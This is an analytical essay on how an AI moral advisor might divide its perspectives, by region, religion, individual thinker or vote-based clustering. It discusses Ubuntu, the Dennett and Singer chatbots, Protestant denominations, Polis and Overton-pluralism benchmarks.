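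The share also depends on the groups compared and the question asked. It is only about 1–2% between ethnic groups within a country, roughly a fifth of the share between countries. Bentzen, Knudsen and colleagues found in *Religion and global cultural diversity* that the importance people give to religion differs across countries five to ten times more than the importance they give to family, politics or work. A question about beef, which Hinduism and Islam both regulate, might therefore divide countries more than the averages suggest.

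*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes a dispute about what these numbers mean. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units. Both sides can be right, because many small differences between countries can together help identify a person's country. In *Machine Learning Culture*, researchers trained a classifier to recognize cultural membership from World Values Survey answers, and its results correlated strongly with the F_ST distances. But an advisor that knows a user's country has the opposite task of guessing the user's answer to one question, and the small differences help very little with that.

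Wightman and colleagues compared the answers of ten recent AI models with those of 50,116 people in Israel and 29 European countries. A person's country predicted how closely the models matched their values about as well as 15 other characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Combining country with those characteristics gave much better predictions than using either alone. The study measured people's agreement with AI models rather than with each other, but its results suggest that a region would work better as part of a perspective than as the whole of it.

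### Religion across borders

Huntington's civilizations combine religion with place. *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) separates the two by calculating cultural F_ST between religious groups within and across 88 countries, using survey answers from 243,118 people. People who shared a religion and a level of commitment to it were more alike than people who did not, even across borders and even when the researchers left out questions about religion. For example, White says in UBC Psychology's *Q&A* that Buddhists in Thailand share some cultural traits with Buddhists in China. Nonreligious people in different countries also resembled one another.

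But Norenzayan says in the same interview that cultural differences were much larger between countries than between religions. Over the whole survey, an Indian Hindu probably has more in common with an Indian Muslim than with a Hindu abroad.

The two Indians may still need different dinner advice. The survey covers subjects as varied as child-rearing, politics and money, and the neighbors may agree about most of them but disagree about eating beef. Overall similarity is a poor guide to any question on which a religion has a specific rule.

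### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in *Identity and Violence* (2006) that sorting people by civilization is a mistake, whether or not the civilizations are thought to clash. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, through their nationality, profession, class, politics, language and diet, and which of them matters depends on the situation. People who call for friendly dialogue between civilizations still put one membership above all the others, and so does an advisor that respectfully presents a "Western view" and an "Islamic view".

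Sen also objects that the labels hide dissent. Huntington classed India as Hindu, although it has one of the largest Muslim populations in the world. Sanskrit literature includes materialists who denied the gods and the afterlife. In the 1590s, the Muslim emperor Akbar was defending religious tolerance in India while the Inquisition in Rome was holding Giordano Bruno, who was burned for heresy in 1600. Listing tolerance as a Western value leaves out much of the history of both India and Europe.

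The dinner question supports Sen. In Kerala, in southern India, many Christians, Muslims and Hindus eat beef. A Bengali Hindu who refuses beef may eat crab, and a Jain would refuse both. On this question, a vegetarian in Delhi may agree more with a vegetarian in Berlin than with their own neighbors.

Defenders of regional units can reply that people in a region share norms that aren't found in any scripture or theory. Iranians of different religions practice *taarof*, a form of courtesy in which a host presses food on a guest and the guest declines at first, often more than once, before accepting. The host may therefore take a simple "no, thank you" as politeness and keep offering. A guest who really doesn't want the food needs to know this, and wouldn't learn it from Ja'fari law or Kant.

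Some evidence also suggests that regions share values. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* links national values to the history of languages and cultures. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) found that values have diverged worldwide but become more similar among neighboring countries.

The reply works better for customs than for moral verdicts. Knowing about *taarof* helps a guest refuse politely but doesn't settle whether to refuse. *Taarof* is also an Iranian custom, while Huntington's Islamic civilization stretches from Morocco to Indonesia. Some researchers have begun to combine affiliations. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), for example, gives models identities such as "Chinese, Buddhist". This answers part of Sen's objection, though he could always point to another affiliation that matters more on a given question.

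### The IEEE list of classical ethics

Engineers ran into the same difficulties when they tried to look beyond Western philosophy. *Classical Ethics in A/IS* is a chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidelines on autonomous and intelligent systems from IEEE, a large professional association. The chapter names utilitarianism, virtue ethics, deontology, Buddhism, Confucianism, Ubuntu traditions (based on a southern African idea about humanity and community) and Shinto (the worship of *kami*, the spirits or gods of Japan). Jared Bielby, who headed the committee that wrote the chapter, told The World (2018) that it was offering standards as "a starting place".

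The list puts three theories next to religions, a philosophical tradition and a concept associated with a continent. Some entries overlap, since many Japanese people visit Shinto shrines and have Buddhist funerals. The West gets three entries and Africa gets one. FaithfulBench and *MoReBench* similarly make the finest divisions within the traditions their builders know best.

The committee asks what "Western ethics" could mean, given that the phrase groups thousands of years of unrelated Greek, Roman and Christian ideas. But it doesn't apply the same doubt to Eastern ethics, which it calls "very different" from Western ethics.

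This weakens the chapter's account of Buddhism. According to the committee, Western ethicists question their assumptions, while Buddhists simply assume that liberation is good and aren't concerned with theoretical questions about where moral norms come from. Śāntideva, who argued for treating everyone's suffering equally, is a clear counterexample. The chapter also compares Buddhism with Epicureanism, consequentialism and virtue ethics, without saying which Buddhists each comparison applies to.

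In a later edition, IEEE groups its examples by region: Aristotelian and Kantian ethics under Western; Shinto, Mohist and Confucian ethics under Eastern; and Ubuntu under African. This is tidier than listing theories alongside continents, but Africa still has only one example. Inverse reports that John Havens, a leader of the IEEE project, described Confucianism, Shinto and Ubuntu as all putting the community before the individual. That description isn't enough to justify giving the three a single entry, because "the community" could mean a family, a village or everyone. Confucius thought a son should cover for a father who had stolen a sheep, and the Mohists attacked Confucians for favoring their own families.

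### Can Ubuntu stand for African ethics?

*Ubuntu* is a word in Zulu and related languages that means roughly "humanness". People often explain it with the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Many other Bantu languages, spoken across central, eastern and southern Africa, have related words. Akan, Yoruba and Amharic, spoken in Ghana, Nigeria and Ethiopia, are not Bantu languages.

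Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa, made the best-known attempt to turn the idea into a theory. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), he collected moral judgments he found to be common in sub-Saharan Africa, such as a preference for consensus over majority rule, and looked for a principle that would explain them. The principle he chose is that an act is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. Harmony combines a shared identity (thinking of oneself as part of a "we") with goodwill toward others. He calls the theory African because its underlying values are more prominent in that region than elsewhere, and he doesn't claim that all Africans, or only Africans, accept it.

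A guest who follows Metz has a strong reason to share the meal, since eating together expresses both identity and goodwill. In later work, Metz holds that beings have moral status if they can take part in harmonious relationships. On this view, many animals, including the cow, have some status because people can care for them, but they have less than humans, who can also care in return. It's less clear whether the crab has any status.

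Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher, gives ubuntu a larger role in *African Philosophy Through Ubuntu* (1999), treating it as the basis of African philosophy as a whole, including its accounts of being, knowledge and law. He divides the word into *ubu-*, being in general, and *-ntu*, the particular forms it takes, and stresses that being is always in motion. He therefore prefers "humanness" to "humanism", which sounds like a finished doctrine. Ramose wrote a critical reply to Metz's article. In his view, ubuntu loses much of its meaning when it becomes a fixed principle that anyone can apply to a dinner.

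The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu drew on the language and thought of the Akan. In *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996), he bases morality on sympathetic impartiality, which means adjusting one's interests to those of others by imagining oneself in their place. He considers this principle universal, unlike customs and taboos, which vary between societies. By that standard, a food ban would usually be a custom, while the host's feelings would be a moral matter.

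In *Philosophy and an African Culture* (1980), Wiredu also warned against comparing African traditional thought with the work of Western philosophers. The fair comparison is with Western traditional thought, such as proverbs and folk beliefs, because African philosophers also argue with one another and with their traditions. A roster that lists Ubuntu beside Kantianism makes the comparison he warned against. Listing "Metz's ubuntu ethics" beside Kant would be fairer, and an entry from Wiredu could be labeled with his name and the word "Akan". Neither entry would represent the view of an Ethiopian Orthodox guest who refuses the crab.

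## Individual thinkers as perspectives

A builder could limit every entry on the roster to one person, as the label "Metz's ubuntu ethics" does. The builder can then load that person's collected works instead of picking an anchor text. The name also makes clear whose views an answer is supposed to represent, and anyone can check the answer against the books. If the thinker is alive, the builder can ask them whether the answer represents their views accurately.

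The builder can also ask the thinker for permission. Anna Strasser helped build a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett with his cooperation. She said in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that making a replica of someone without asking would be wrong.

### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

The easiest method is to tell a general-purpose model to answer as Kant. The model then relies on its training data, which *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes as including secondary texts, popular articles and informal commentary as well as the philosophers' own works. The model's answers are therefore likely to mix Kant's views with those of his commentators.

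With retrieval, the software cuts the author's works into short passages, finds the ones closest in meaning to the user's question, and adds them to the prompt. The builder can add a new book without retraining and can show users the passages. But the search can miss a relevant passage if the author discussed the question in different terms.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on an author's works, which makes it more likely to write what the author would have written. The model can pick up the author's style and usual ways of arguing, but it doesn't give the user a source page to check. It also keeps much of what it learned before, including other people's opinions.

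### The Dennett experiment

In a study published in 2023, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on Dennett's writings. They then asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, on subjects such as free will and whether a robot could have beliefs, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. For each question, judges saw Dennett's answer alongside the model's four and tried to identify his.

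| Judges | Number | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | 24% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The team had expected the experts to be right 80% of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own.

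The machine did less well than the result suggests. The experts' wrong choices were split among four machine answers per question, so the average machine answer got about 12% of all choices, and Dennett's got about four times as many. Experts could also pick a machine answer because it sounded like Dennett, even if it got his view wrong. Dennett thought most of the machine's answers were pretty good but that a few were nonsense or plainly missed his views, and a user who sees only one answer can't tell which kind it is. Today's models would probably do better, but Dennett died in 2024 and can't check their answers.

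### The Peter Singer chatbot

Peter Singer has a chatbot based on his work, and he can still check its answers. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) describes how Sankalpa Ghose built it using retrieval from Singer's writings and interview transcripts, along with detailed instructions about topics and character. It opened to the public in fall 2024. By January 2025, users in 100 countries had exchanged more than 80,000 messages with it, according to *Is that what I think like?* (Ghose, 2025).

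The most informative check so far is a single conversation in which Matti Häyry, a philosopher who has known Singer for decades, interviewed the bot about whether a tiny roundworm might be sentient. Singer later read the exchange and found nothing really wrong, but was puzzled that the bot brought up the precautionary principle. He explained that for a utilitarian, the principle is only a reminder that people give too little weight to small risks of disaster. Häyry had asked in his first question what followed "in the name of precaution", so the bot may have adopted his framework.

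Singer would also have said more clearly that the worm is unlikely to feel pain, and he would have argued against Häyry's negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. Singer objected that this view, taken strictly, forbids giving one person a pinprick even to make billions of people much happier. The bot had called Häyry's outlook "thoughtful and radical" without raising any objection. Omitting the objection is a serious fault in a multi-perspective advisor, since users consult one partly to find out where the perspectives disagree.

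Ghose says he chose the mildness. He had instructed the bot to be friendly, and he worries about users who try to manipulate it into saying something outrageous. The underlying model may contribute too. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared 3,846 decisions with what each model did without the persona. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's default was one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious. These were fictional characters, but a roster of philosophers who all run on the same model could share its caution and so agree more than the real philosophers do.

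The philosopher Nigel Warburton had nearly the opposite complaint. He wrote in *Everyday Philosophy* that he found the bot more hectoring than Singer himself, and disliked that it ended an answer about meat by asking whether he had considered changing his diet. The bot also switched between speaking as Singer and speaking about him. The two complaints about its manner can both be fair, since Singer's post announcing the bot said that it uses the Socratic method and poses challenging questions, so it can press users about their diet and still hardly ever tell them they are wrong.

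The Inter-American Development Bank put the same questions about AI and education to Singer and to the bot modelled on him. It found their answers closely aligned, though Singer suspected the bot was "a bit more cautious". This evidence all comes from a handful of conversations, and in Häyry's comparison Singer had read the bot's answers before giving his own.

### Singer on the beef and crab

Singer has already answered much of the dinner question. *Animal Liberation Now*, his 2023 revision of *Animal Liberation*, treats crabs as sentient beings whose interests deserve equal consideration, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bioethics Professor Peter Singer Renews His Fight For Animal Rights*. In an interview with Schiffman (2023), *Talking with Peter Singer, Hero to the Animal Rights Movement*, he said that oysters very probably feel nothing. He also rejected grass-fed beef, even from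 cows that had lived well, because of the greenhouse gases.

Singer's advice is mainly about buying. Moore notes in *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?* that Singer urges readers to change what they buy. In *About Me*, Singer calls himself a "flexible vegan" and says the point is to minimize support for industries that make animals miserable. This is compatible with the utilitarian case for eating what a friend has already bought.

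His own exceptions don't go that far. He sometimes eats oysters, mussels, dairy or eggs when traveling, according to Green Matters' *Peter Singer's 'Animal Liberation Now' Adds Climate Change Discourse*. In a 2006 interview with Mother Jones, he said he was happy to eat vegetarian food that isn't vegan at other people's homes. An entry under his name should therefore say that Singer would probably decline both the beef and the crab, and mark this as an inference.

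Alberto Giubilini, one of the two philosophers who proposed the artificial moral advisor, has discussed almost the same dinner. In *Why Vegetarians Should Be Prepared to Bend Their Own Rules* (2017), he imagines a host who forgets that a guest is vegetarian and serves her a pork chop. He thinks, as the title indicates, that she should be prepared to bend her rule. An entry for utilitarianism could reasonably side with him if refusing would do no good, but an entry for Peter Singer could do so only if Singer himself does.

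### Early and late views

Singer writes on the same page, "My views are not fixed." He used to be a preference utilitarian and now leans toward hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts pleasure and suffering. He is therefore reconsidering his position that killing is worse when the victim can see itself as existing over time. On the older view, a painless death takes relatively little from a cow with no plans, whereas on the newer one it takes whatever pleasant life she had left, whether or not she could foresee it. The chatbot told Häyry that it is a hedonistic utilitarian, but a system that retrieves passages by topic could still give it one that Singer wrote as a preference utilitarian.

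Muslim jurists long ago faced the problem of a thinker who changed his mind. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, revised many of his rulings after he moved from Iraq to Egypt. His followers distinguish his old doctrine from his new one and follow the new, except on a short list of questions. A builder could likewise date each of a thinker's views and state which one prevails. Some AI researchers already date their personas. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) sets its Charles Darwin persona at about 1882 and limits his knowledge to match.

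### Whose Kant?

Kant argued in a 1797 essay that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Christine Korsgaard replied in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that one of Kant's own tests allows this lie. The test asks whether an action would still work if everyone in the same position did it. The murderer is hiding his purpose and assumes you don't know it, so he would believe your answer even if everyone lied to murderers. But she thinks Kant's rule against treating people merely as means forbids the lie. A bot named "Kant" would give opposite advice about the murderer depending on whether it followed the essay or Korsgaard's reading of the test. Under either one, it would be wrong for a dinner guest to lie about having a shellfish allergy.

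News For Wombats (2026) points out in *Philosophy and the robot overlords* that philosophers try to understand a position by looking at what its author wrote, and that language models aren't built to preserve exact wording. Retrieval helps with the wording, but somebody still has to interpret the passage. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a prototype called Pensatura that keeps rival readings of a text with their sources and separates improvements from what the author argued. An advisor that did the same could offer "Kant, as Korsgaard reads him", and *MoReBench* could have marked compassion as an addition to Aristotle's list of virtues.

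### Questions the thinker never answered

Epictetus, whom Volkman and Gabriels suggest as a mentor, says we should behave in life as we would at a banquet, taking a moderate share of each dish as it comes around. He uses the banquet as a comparison to explain how to wait patiently for things like wealth and public office, but a model could easily quote the passage as permission for our guest to eat the beef and crab. Epictetus's teacher Musonius Rufus, also a Stoic, held that meat suits wild animals and dulls the mind. If the model filled gaps in Epictetus with Musonius's views, it would give our guest the opposite advice.

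A builder can test this kind of guesswork by withholding an answer the author gave and asking the model to predict it. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) scores simulated researchers in a similar way. A proposal gets five points if its technical core is identical to the real author's and fewer if only the general field matches.

Ideas should be scored separately from style. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) rated imitations of novelists on linguistic style and narrative structure, which makes sense for novels. But a bot could write exactly like Singer and still be wrong about what he thinks of crabs. The reverse happened while Ghose was developing his bot. Singer told him that its answers were accurate but that he himself never uses the word "delves".

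### Thinkers who left no books

A roster of individual thinkers depends a good deal on whose teaching happened to survive, and on who had the education and leisure to write. Chrysippus did more than anyone to make Stoicism a system, and ancient sources credit him with over 700 books, none of which survives whole. Epictetus apparently published nothing, but his student Arrian wrote down his teaching, so a developer today can build an Epictetus bot much more easily than a Chrysippus bot.

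Treating individual thinkers as perspectives also leaves out moral traditions that people pass on through proverbs, rituals and the judgment of elders. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models can answer like writers from a given period, cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds of the people who wrote them. Someone building an AI advisor has even less to work with when a tradition has no texts.

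From the 1970s, the Kenyan philosopher Henry Odera Oruka tried to record oral thought by interviewing elders whom their communities considered wise. He published some of the conversations in *Sage Philosophy* (1990) under the elders' names. He distinguished folk sages, who know their community's beliefs well, from philosophic sages, who also criticize them. The Nigerian philosopher Peter Bodunrin objected that such a conversation is a joint product of the elder and the trained philosopher asking the questions. That is a fair description, but it applies to Arrian's notes too, and an entry can name both people. A harder problem is that Oruka favored elders who disagreed with their neighbors, so a roster of philosophic sages would leave out what the neighbors thought.

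### Philosophers and religious authorities

A philosopher gives readers reasons, and how good those reasons are doesn't depend on who gave them. If Singer announced that crabs feel nothing, a reader convinced by his earlier arguments could still refuse to eat crab. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) treats Aristotle this way, using him as a philosophical source and "not as an authority that supplies fixed answers".

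For some believers, a ruling counts because of who issued it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such reasons content-independent, since they depend on the source of an instruction and not on its merits. Twelver Shia who follow a living jurist have such a reason to avoid crab if he forbids it, even if they find his argument weak. Orthodox Jews often follow individual rabbis too. Moshe Feinstein, a leading authority in twentieth-century America, permitted ordinary commercial milk because government inspection made it unlikely that dairies had mixed in milk from forbidden animals. The Lubavitcher Rebbe, Menachem Schneerson, urged his followers to drink only milk produced under Jewish supervision. For these believers, it is natural to treat one jurist or rabbi as one perspective, because they follow individuals when deciding what to eat and drink.

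Entries for philosophers and jurists need different safeguards. A model's extrapolation from Singer may be a good argument even if Singer would reject it, so clearly labeling it as an extrapolation is enough. But only a jurist can issue his rulings, so a model's extrapolation from them isn't a ruling, however plausible it sounds. An advisor should quote the jurist's actual rulings and, if none addresses the question, refer the user to his office.

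The pope is a complicated case because his authority belongs to his office and he doesn't exercise it every time he speaks. In 2025 Pope Leo XIV refused a request to authorize an artificial version of himself that would give visitors personal audiences and answer their questions. Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the pope is "high on the list" of people whom an avatar should not represent. He worried that people would end up in a fake world and wonder what was true. A Catholic who wants to know whether to eat beef on a Friday in Lent can check the Church's published rule without consulting a virtual pope.

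## Tests for splitting or merging perspectives

Whichever unit a builder picks, some candidates will look too similar for separate entries and others too different to share one. Four tests can help decide whether two bodies of thought are one perspective:

- Same advice: do they tell the same person to do the same thing?
- Same reasons: do they give the same grounds for it?
- Same authorities: do their followers settle disputes by the same texts, people or institutions?
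- Mutual recognition: do the followers of each accept the others as members of the same group?

All four tests apply to lived traditions. For normative theories, only the tests of advice and reasons are much use, because utilitarians, for example, have no authority that settles their disputes or decides who can join them.

### Where the tests disagree

The Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA) and the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod both accept the Book of Concord, a 1580 collection of Lutheran confessions. But only the ELCA ordains women, and the two churches are not in communion. The ELCA is in full communion with the Episcopal Church and with the Presbyterian Church (USA), whose confessions are Calvinist. A builder who groups perspectives by shared authorities would put the two Lutheran churches together, while one who groups them by mutual recognition would put the ELCA with the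 Presbyterians.

Recognition also makes counting difficult. If A and B are one perspective, and so are B and C, then A and C should be one too. But the ELCA's two agreements did not bring Presbyterians and Episcopalians into full communion with each other. Recognition can also be one-sided. The Catholic Church accepts Orthodox baptisms, but monasteries on Mount Athos in Greece rebaptize Catholic converts.

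Two groups can read the same book without accepting the same authority. Orthodox Christians and Eastern Catholics both read the sayings of the Desert Fathers and Mothers, which Kadous and colleagues chose as the anchor text for Eastern Christianity. But only Eastern Catholics accept the pope's authority, and neither group uses the sayings to settle that dispute.

Philosophical theories can also give the same advice for different reasons. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism condemn the same acts, and he compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain. If he was right, these theories count as one perspective by the advice test and three by the reasons test. In a commentary printed with the book, Susan Wolf doubted that unifying them was worthwhile, since each tradition emphasizes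 values that the others neglect.

Two act utilitarians who disagree only about whether crabs can suffer will also give the dinner guest opposite advice, but for the same moral reason. Listing them as separate perspectives would make a disagreement about biology look like one about ethics.

| Pair | Same advice | Same reasons | Same authorities | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELCA and Missouri Synod | Not on ordaining women | Partly | Mostly | Not in communion |
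| Hanafi and Ja'fari schools, on crab | Yes | No | Only in part | Yes, under the Amman Message |
| Kantians and rule consequentialists, if Parfit is right | Yes | No | None | Doesn't apply |
| Two utilitarians who disagree about crab pain | No | Yes | None | Doesn't apply |

### One guide for six Protestant families

Kadous and colleagues had to choose among these tests when they added Protestants to FaithfulBench. All Protestants accept the same 66-book Bible, but each denomination has its own confession, which binds only the churches that adopt it. The team first wrote 100 scenarios for six denominational families and used one shared guide for all of them. Scores averaged +0.79 on Lutheran scenarios but only +0.32 on Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and they dropped these scenarios from the benchmark.

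They then tried to measure the disagreement directly, using a plan they had registered in advance. They wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions, and a language model answered each one seven times, using only the texts that one tradition considers authoritative:

| Tradition | Main texts |
|---|---|
| Lutheran | Book of Concord |
| Reformed | Westminster Standards, Three Forms of Unity |
| Anglican | Thirty-Nine Articles |
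| Baptist | Baptist Faith and Message |
| Methodist | Articles of Religion, Wesley's Standard Sermons |
| Pentecostal | Classical statements of fundamental truths |
| Anabaptist | Schleitheim, Dordrecht and 1995 Mennonite confessions |

Two more models compared the seven answers blind, and a third settled their disagreements. On 39 of the 50 questions (78%), the concrete advice was the same for all seven traditions. On 3 questions (6%) it differed only in emphasis, and on 8 (16%) in substance. The substantive disagreements were mainly about the use of force, oaths, and rules about the body, the calendar, money, and the household.

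The final Protestant module has 36 of the 39 agreed questions. The team removed one because all seven traditions were silent on it, and two because reviewers thought mainline and evangelical Protestants would answer them differently.

By the advice test, these Protestants are mostly one perspective. But the 78% depends heavily on which questions the team chose. If the team had added ten questions about war and oaths, and the traditions had disagreed on all of them, the figure would have fallen to 39 out of 60, or 65%. The test also requires unanimity, so one dissenter counts as much as a seven-way split. The Schleitheim Confession of 1527 forbids Christians to use the sword or swear oaths, while the Lutheran, Anglican and Reformed confessions allow both in some circumstances. On those two topics, a builder might only need to give the Anabaptists a separate entry rather than write one for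 each of the seven traditions.

Kadous and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- One model family wrote and coded all seven sets of answers. This could have inflated the agreement, since a model with a habitual pastoral style may give similar advice whichever confession it is reading.
- The benchmark doesn't score the disputed questions at all. The team therefore calls the Protestant score an upper bound on how well a model serves any particular Protestant. That is likely but not certain, because a model that knew the user's denomination might do just as well on a disputed question.
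- Splits within denominations remain unresolved, such as the one between the ELCA and the Missouri Synod, or between the Southern Baptist Convention and the more moderate Cooperative Baptist Fellowship.
- To check that the 36 questions represent Protestants in general, the team compared them with two evangelical statements of belief, which mainline Protestants would not accept as representative.

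The mainline–evangelical division is hard to represent in a list of denominations because it splits many denominational families. Public Square Magazine lists Episcopal, Presbyterian, Lutheran, United Methodist and American Baptist churches as mainline, but most of these families also have evangelical churches. Choosing seven traditions in advance also hides any disagreement with the ones left out. The seven do not include Seventh-day Adventists, so whether to eat crab would probably have counted as a question on which Protestants agree.

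Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, merges more traditions. In *The Flourishing AI Benchmark*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) judge models by a single Christian understanding of human flourishing with seven dimensions. Gloo's *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* describes the standard as drawn from Scripture, the historic creeds and moral teaching that Christian traditions share. It reports that 20 models scored 17 points lower on average by this standard than by a general pluralistic one. A single average can't show whether the models served Lutherans better than Methodists. Kadous and colleagues noticed that kind of difference only because they had scored each family separately.

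### Grouping people by their votes

The four tests compare groups that already have names. Another method is to ask many people what they think and let software find the groups. Taiwan did this when it was deciding how to regulate Uber, using an open-source program called Polis. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the steps:

1. People submit short statements, such as "A guest should eat whatever the host cooks," and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements.
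2. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. If someone hasn't seen a statement, the software fills in the average vote on it, and it leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.
3. Principal component analysis, the procedure behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, turns the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together.
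4. A procedure called k-means divides the map into k groups. It places k centers, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats until little changes. The software tries every k from 2 to 5.
5. It chooses the k with the best silhouette score, which compares a person's average distance from their own group (a) with their average distance from the nearest other group (b):

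silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Someone at distance 1 from their own group and 4 from the nearest other group has a silhouette score of 3/4. A score near 0 means the person could belong to either group.

Polis also looks for statements that every group supports. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. If there are two groups and 80% of each agrees that a guest should at least taste everything, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the software then splits one group in two, with 80% support in each half, the score drops to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, although nobody has changed their mind.

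The number of groups depends partly on the software. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analyzed 119 Polis conversations and found that Polis had reported two groups in about three quarters of them. Two is also the minimum, so Polis divides participants even when they agree about nearly everything. It starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on how the earlier votes came in. When Gelauff regrouped the same final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upward. Gelauff claims only that the votes alone don't determine the number of groups, not that the new numbers are more accurate.

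The people who run a conversation also influence the groups. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements and could reject participants' statements. If no statement mentions boiling live crabs, the software can't separate the people who object to it from those who don't. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that any reference set of viewpoints depends on who proposed them, who judged them defensible, and how those judges handled disagreement.

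### Measuring Overton pluralism

The Overton window is the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the idea to define a goal for AI systems, which is to give "Overton-pluralistic" responses that contain every reasonable answer in the window. It adds that a badly defined window could lead a model into false balance, presenting a weak position as equal to a strong one.

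Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how close models come to this goal. They recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about politics and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft. Each participant took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For each question, participants wrote a short answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten other participants' answers.

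For each question, software adapted from Polis then grouped the participants by their votes. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and a model covers it if the people in the group give the model's answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over all the questions. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, the software found six viewpoints. A response that covered two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, would score 2/6 = 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

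Adjusted for differences between questions, the scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, and the best answers of all eight models combined would have scored only 0.69. The eight models are now old. In a later run on the political questions, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the participants' ratings, the somewhat newer GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.33 and 0.19.

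### What changes the number of clusters

On the political questions, the software found from 3 viewpoints (on trans rights) to 19 (on firing government workers). The average was 9.6 for political questions and 7.1 for the others. Some of this variation must reflect real differences in how much people disagree, but the counts also depend on the software's settings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried maximums of 10 and 20 clusters, where Polis would have reported at most five groups. They also tried minimum cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 5 people, and three values for each of two distance thresholds. For each question, they kept the one of these 54 combinations with the best silhouette score.

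Allowing clusters of one person can greatly change the coverage scores. On gay conversion therapy, the software found 13 viewpoint clusters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them, so its coverage was 2/13, or 0.15, although those two clusters contained 82% of the participants. The published percentages fit a total of 61 participants, 50 of them in the two large clusters, which would leave one person in each of the other 11. If the software had dropped one-person clusters, the same answer would have scored 2/2, or 1.

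The choice of questions also affects which model scores highest. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest score of the eight models on the political questions and the highest on the rest. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others. It also came first in an earlier study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 questions.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that participants approved of 85% of the answers from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters, which they offer as evidence that the clusters are real. Some of this gap arises because the software formed the clusters from the same votes. The 49% approval rate also suggests that many clusters overlap. A written answer usually contains both advice and a reason, so someone who votes against it may reject only the reason, and the software can't distinguish that from rejecting the advice.

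Some researchers avoid grouping people. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's answers into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model covers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's output with individual human answers, without using categories. These methods are useful for evaluating a model, but an advisor that organizes its answers under headings still has to decide how many to use.

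A coverage score is not a reason to present as many perspectives as possible. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that OvertonScore always improves as a response adds perspectives, even though adding one group's view can make another group like the response less, and long responses are harder to read.

### Splitting only where the advice differs

Opinion clusters change from one question to the next, and a builder could also regroup named traditions for each question, splitting schools where they give different advice and merging them where they agree. The advisor would answer from each school's own sources, compare the answers, and then write one entry for each distinct piece of advice, labeled with every school that gives it.

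This rule clearly works better than a fixed list for the dinner questions. Hanafis would share an entry with Ja'faris on the crab but with the other Sunni schools on beef from a Christian butcher, and no fixed list could group them correctly for both. Protestants would need only one entry on most of the 50 pastoral questions, which leaves room to explain the disagreements on the others.

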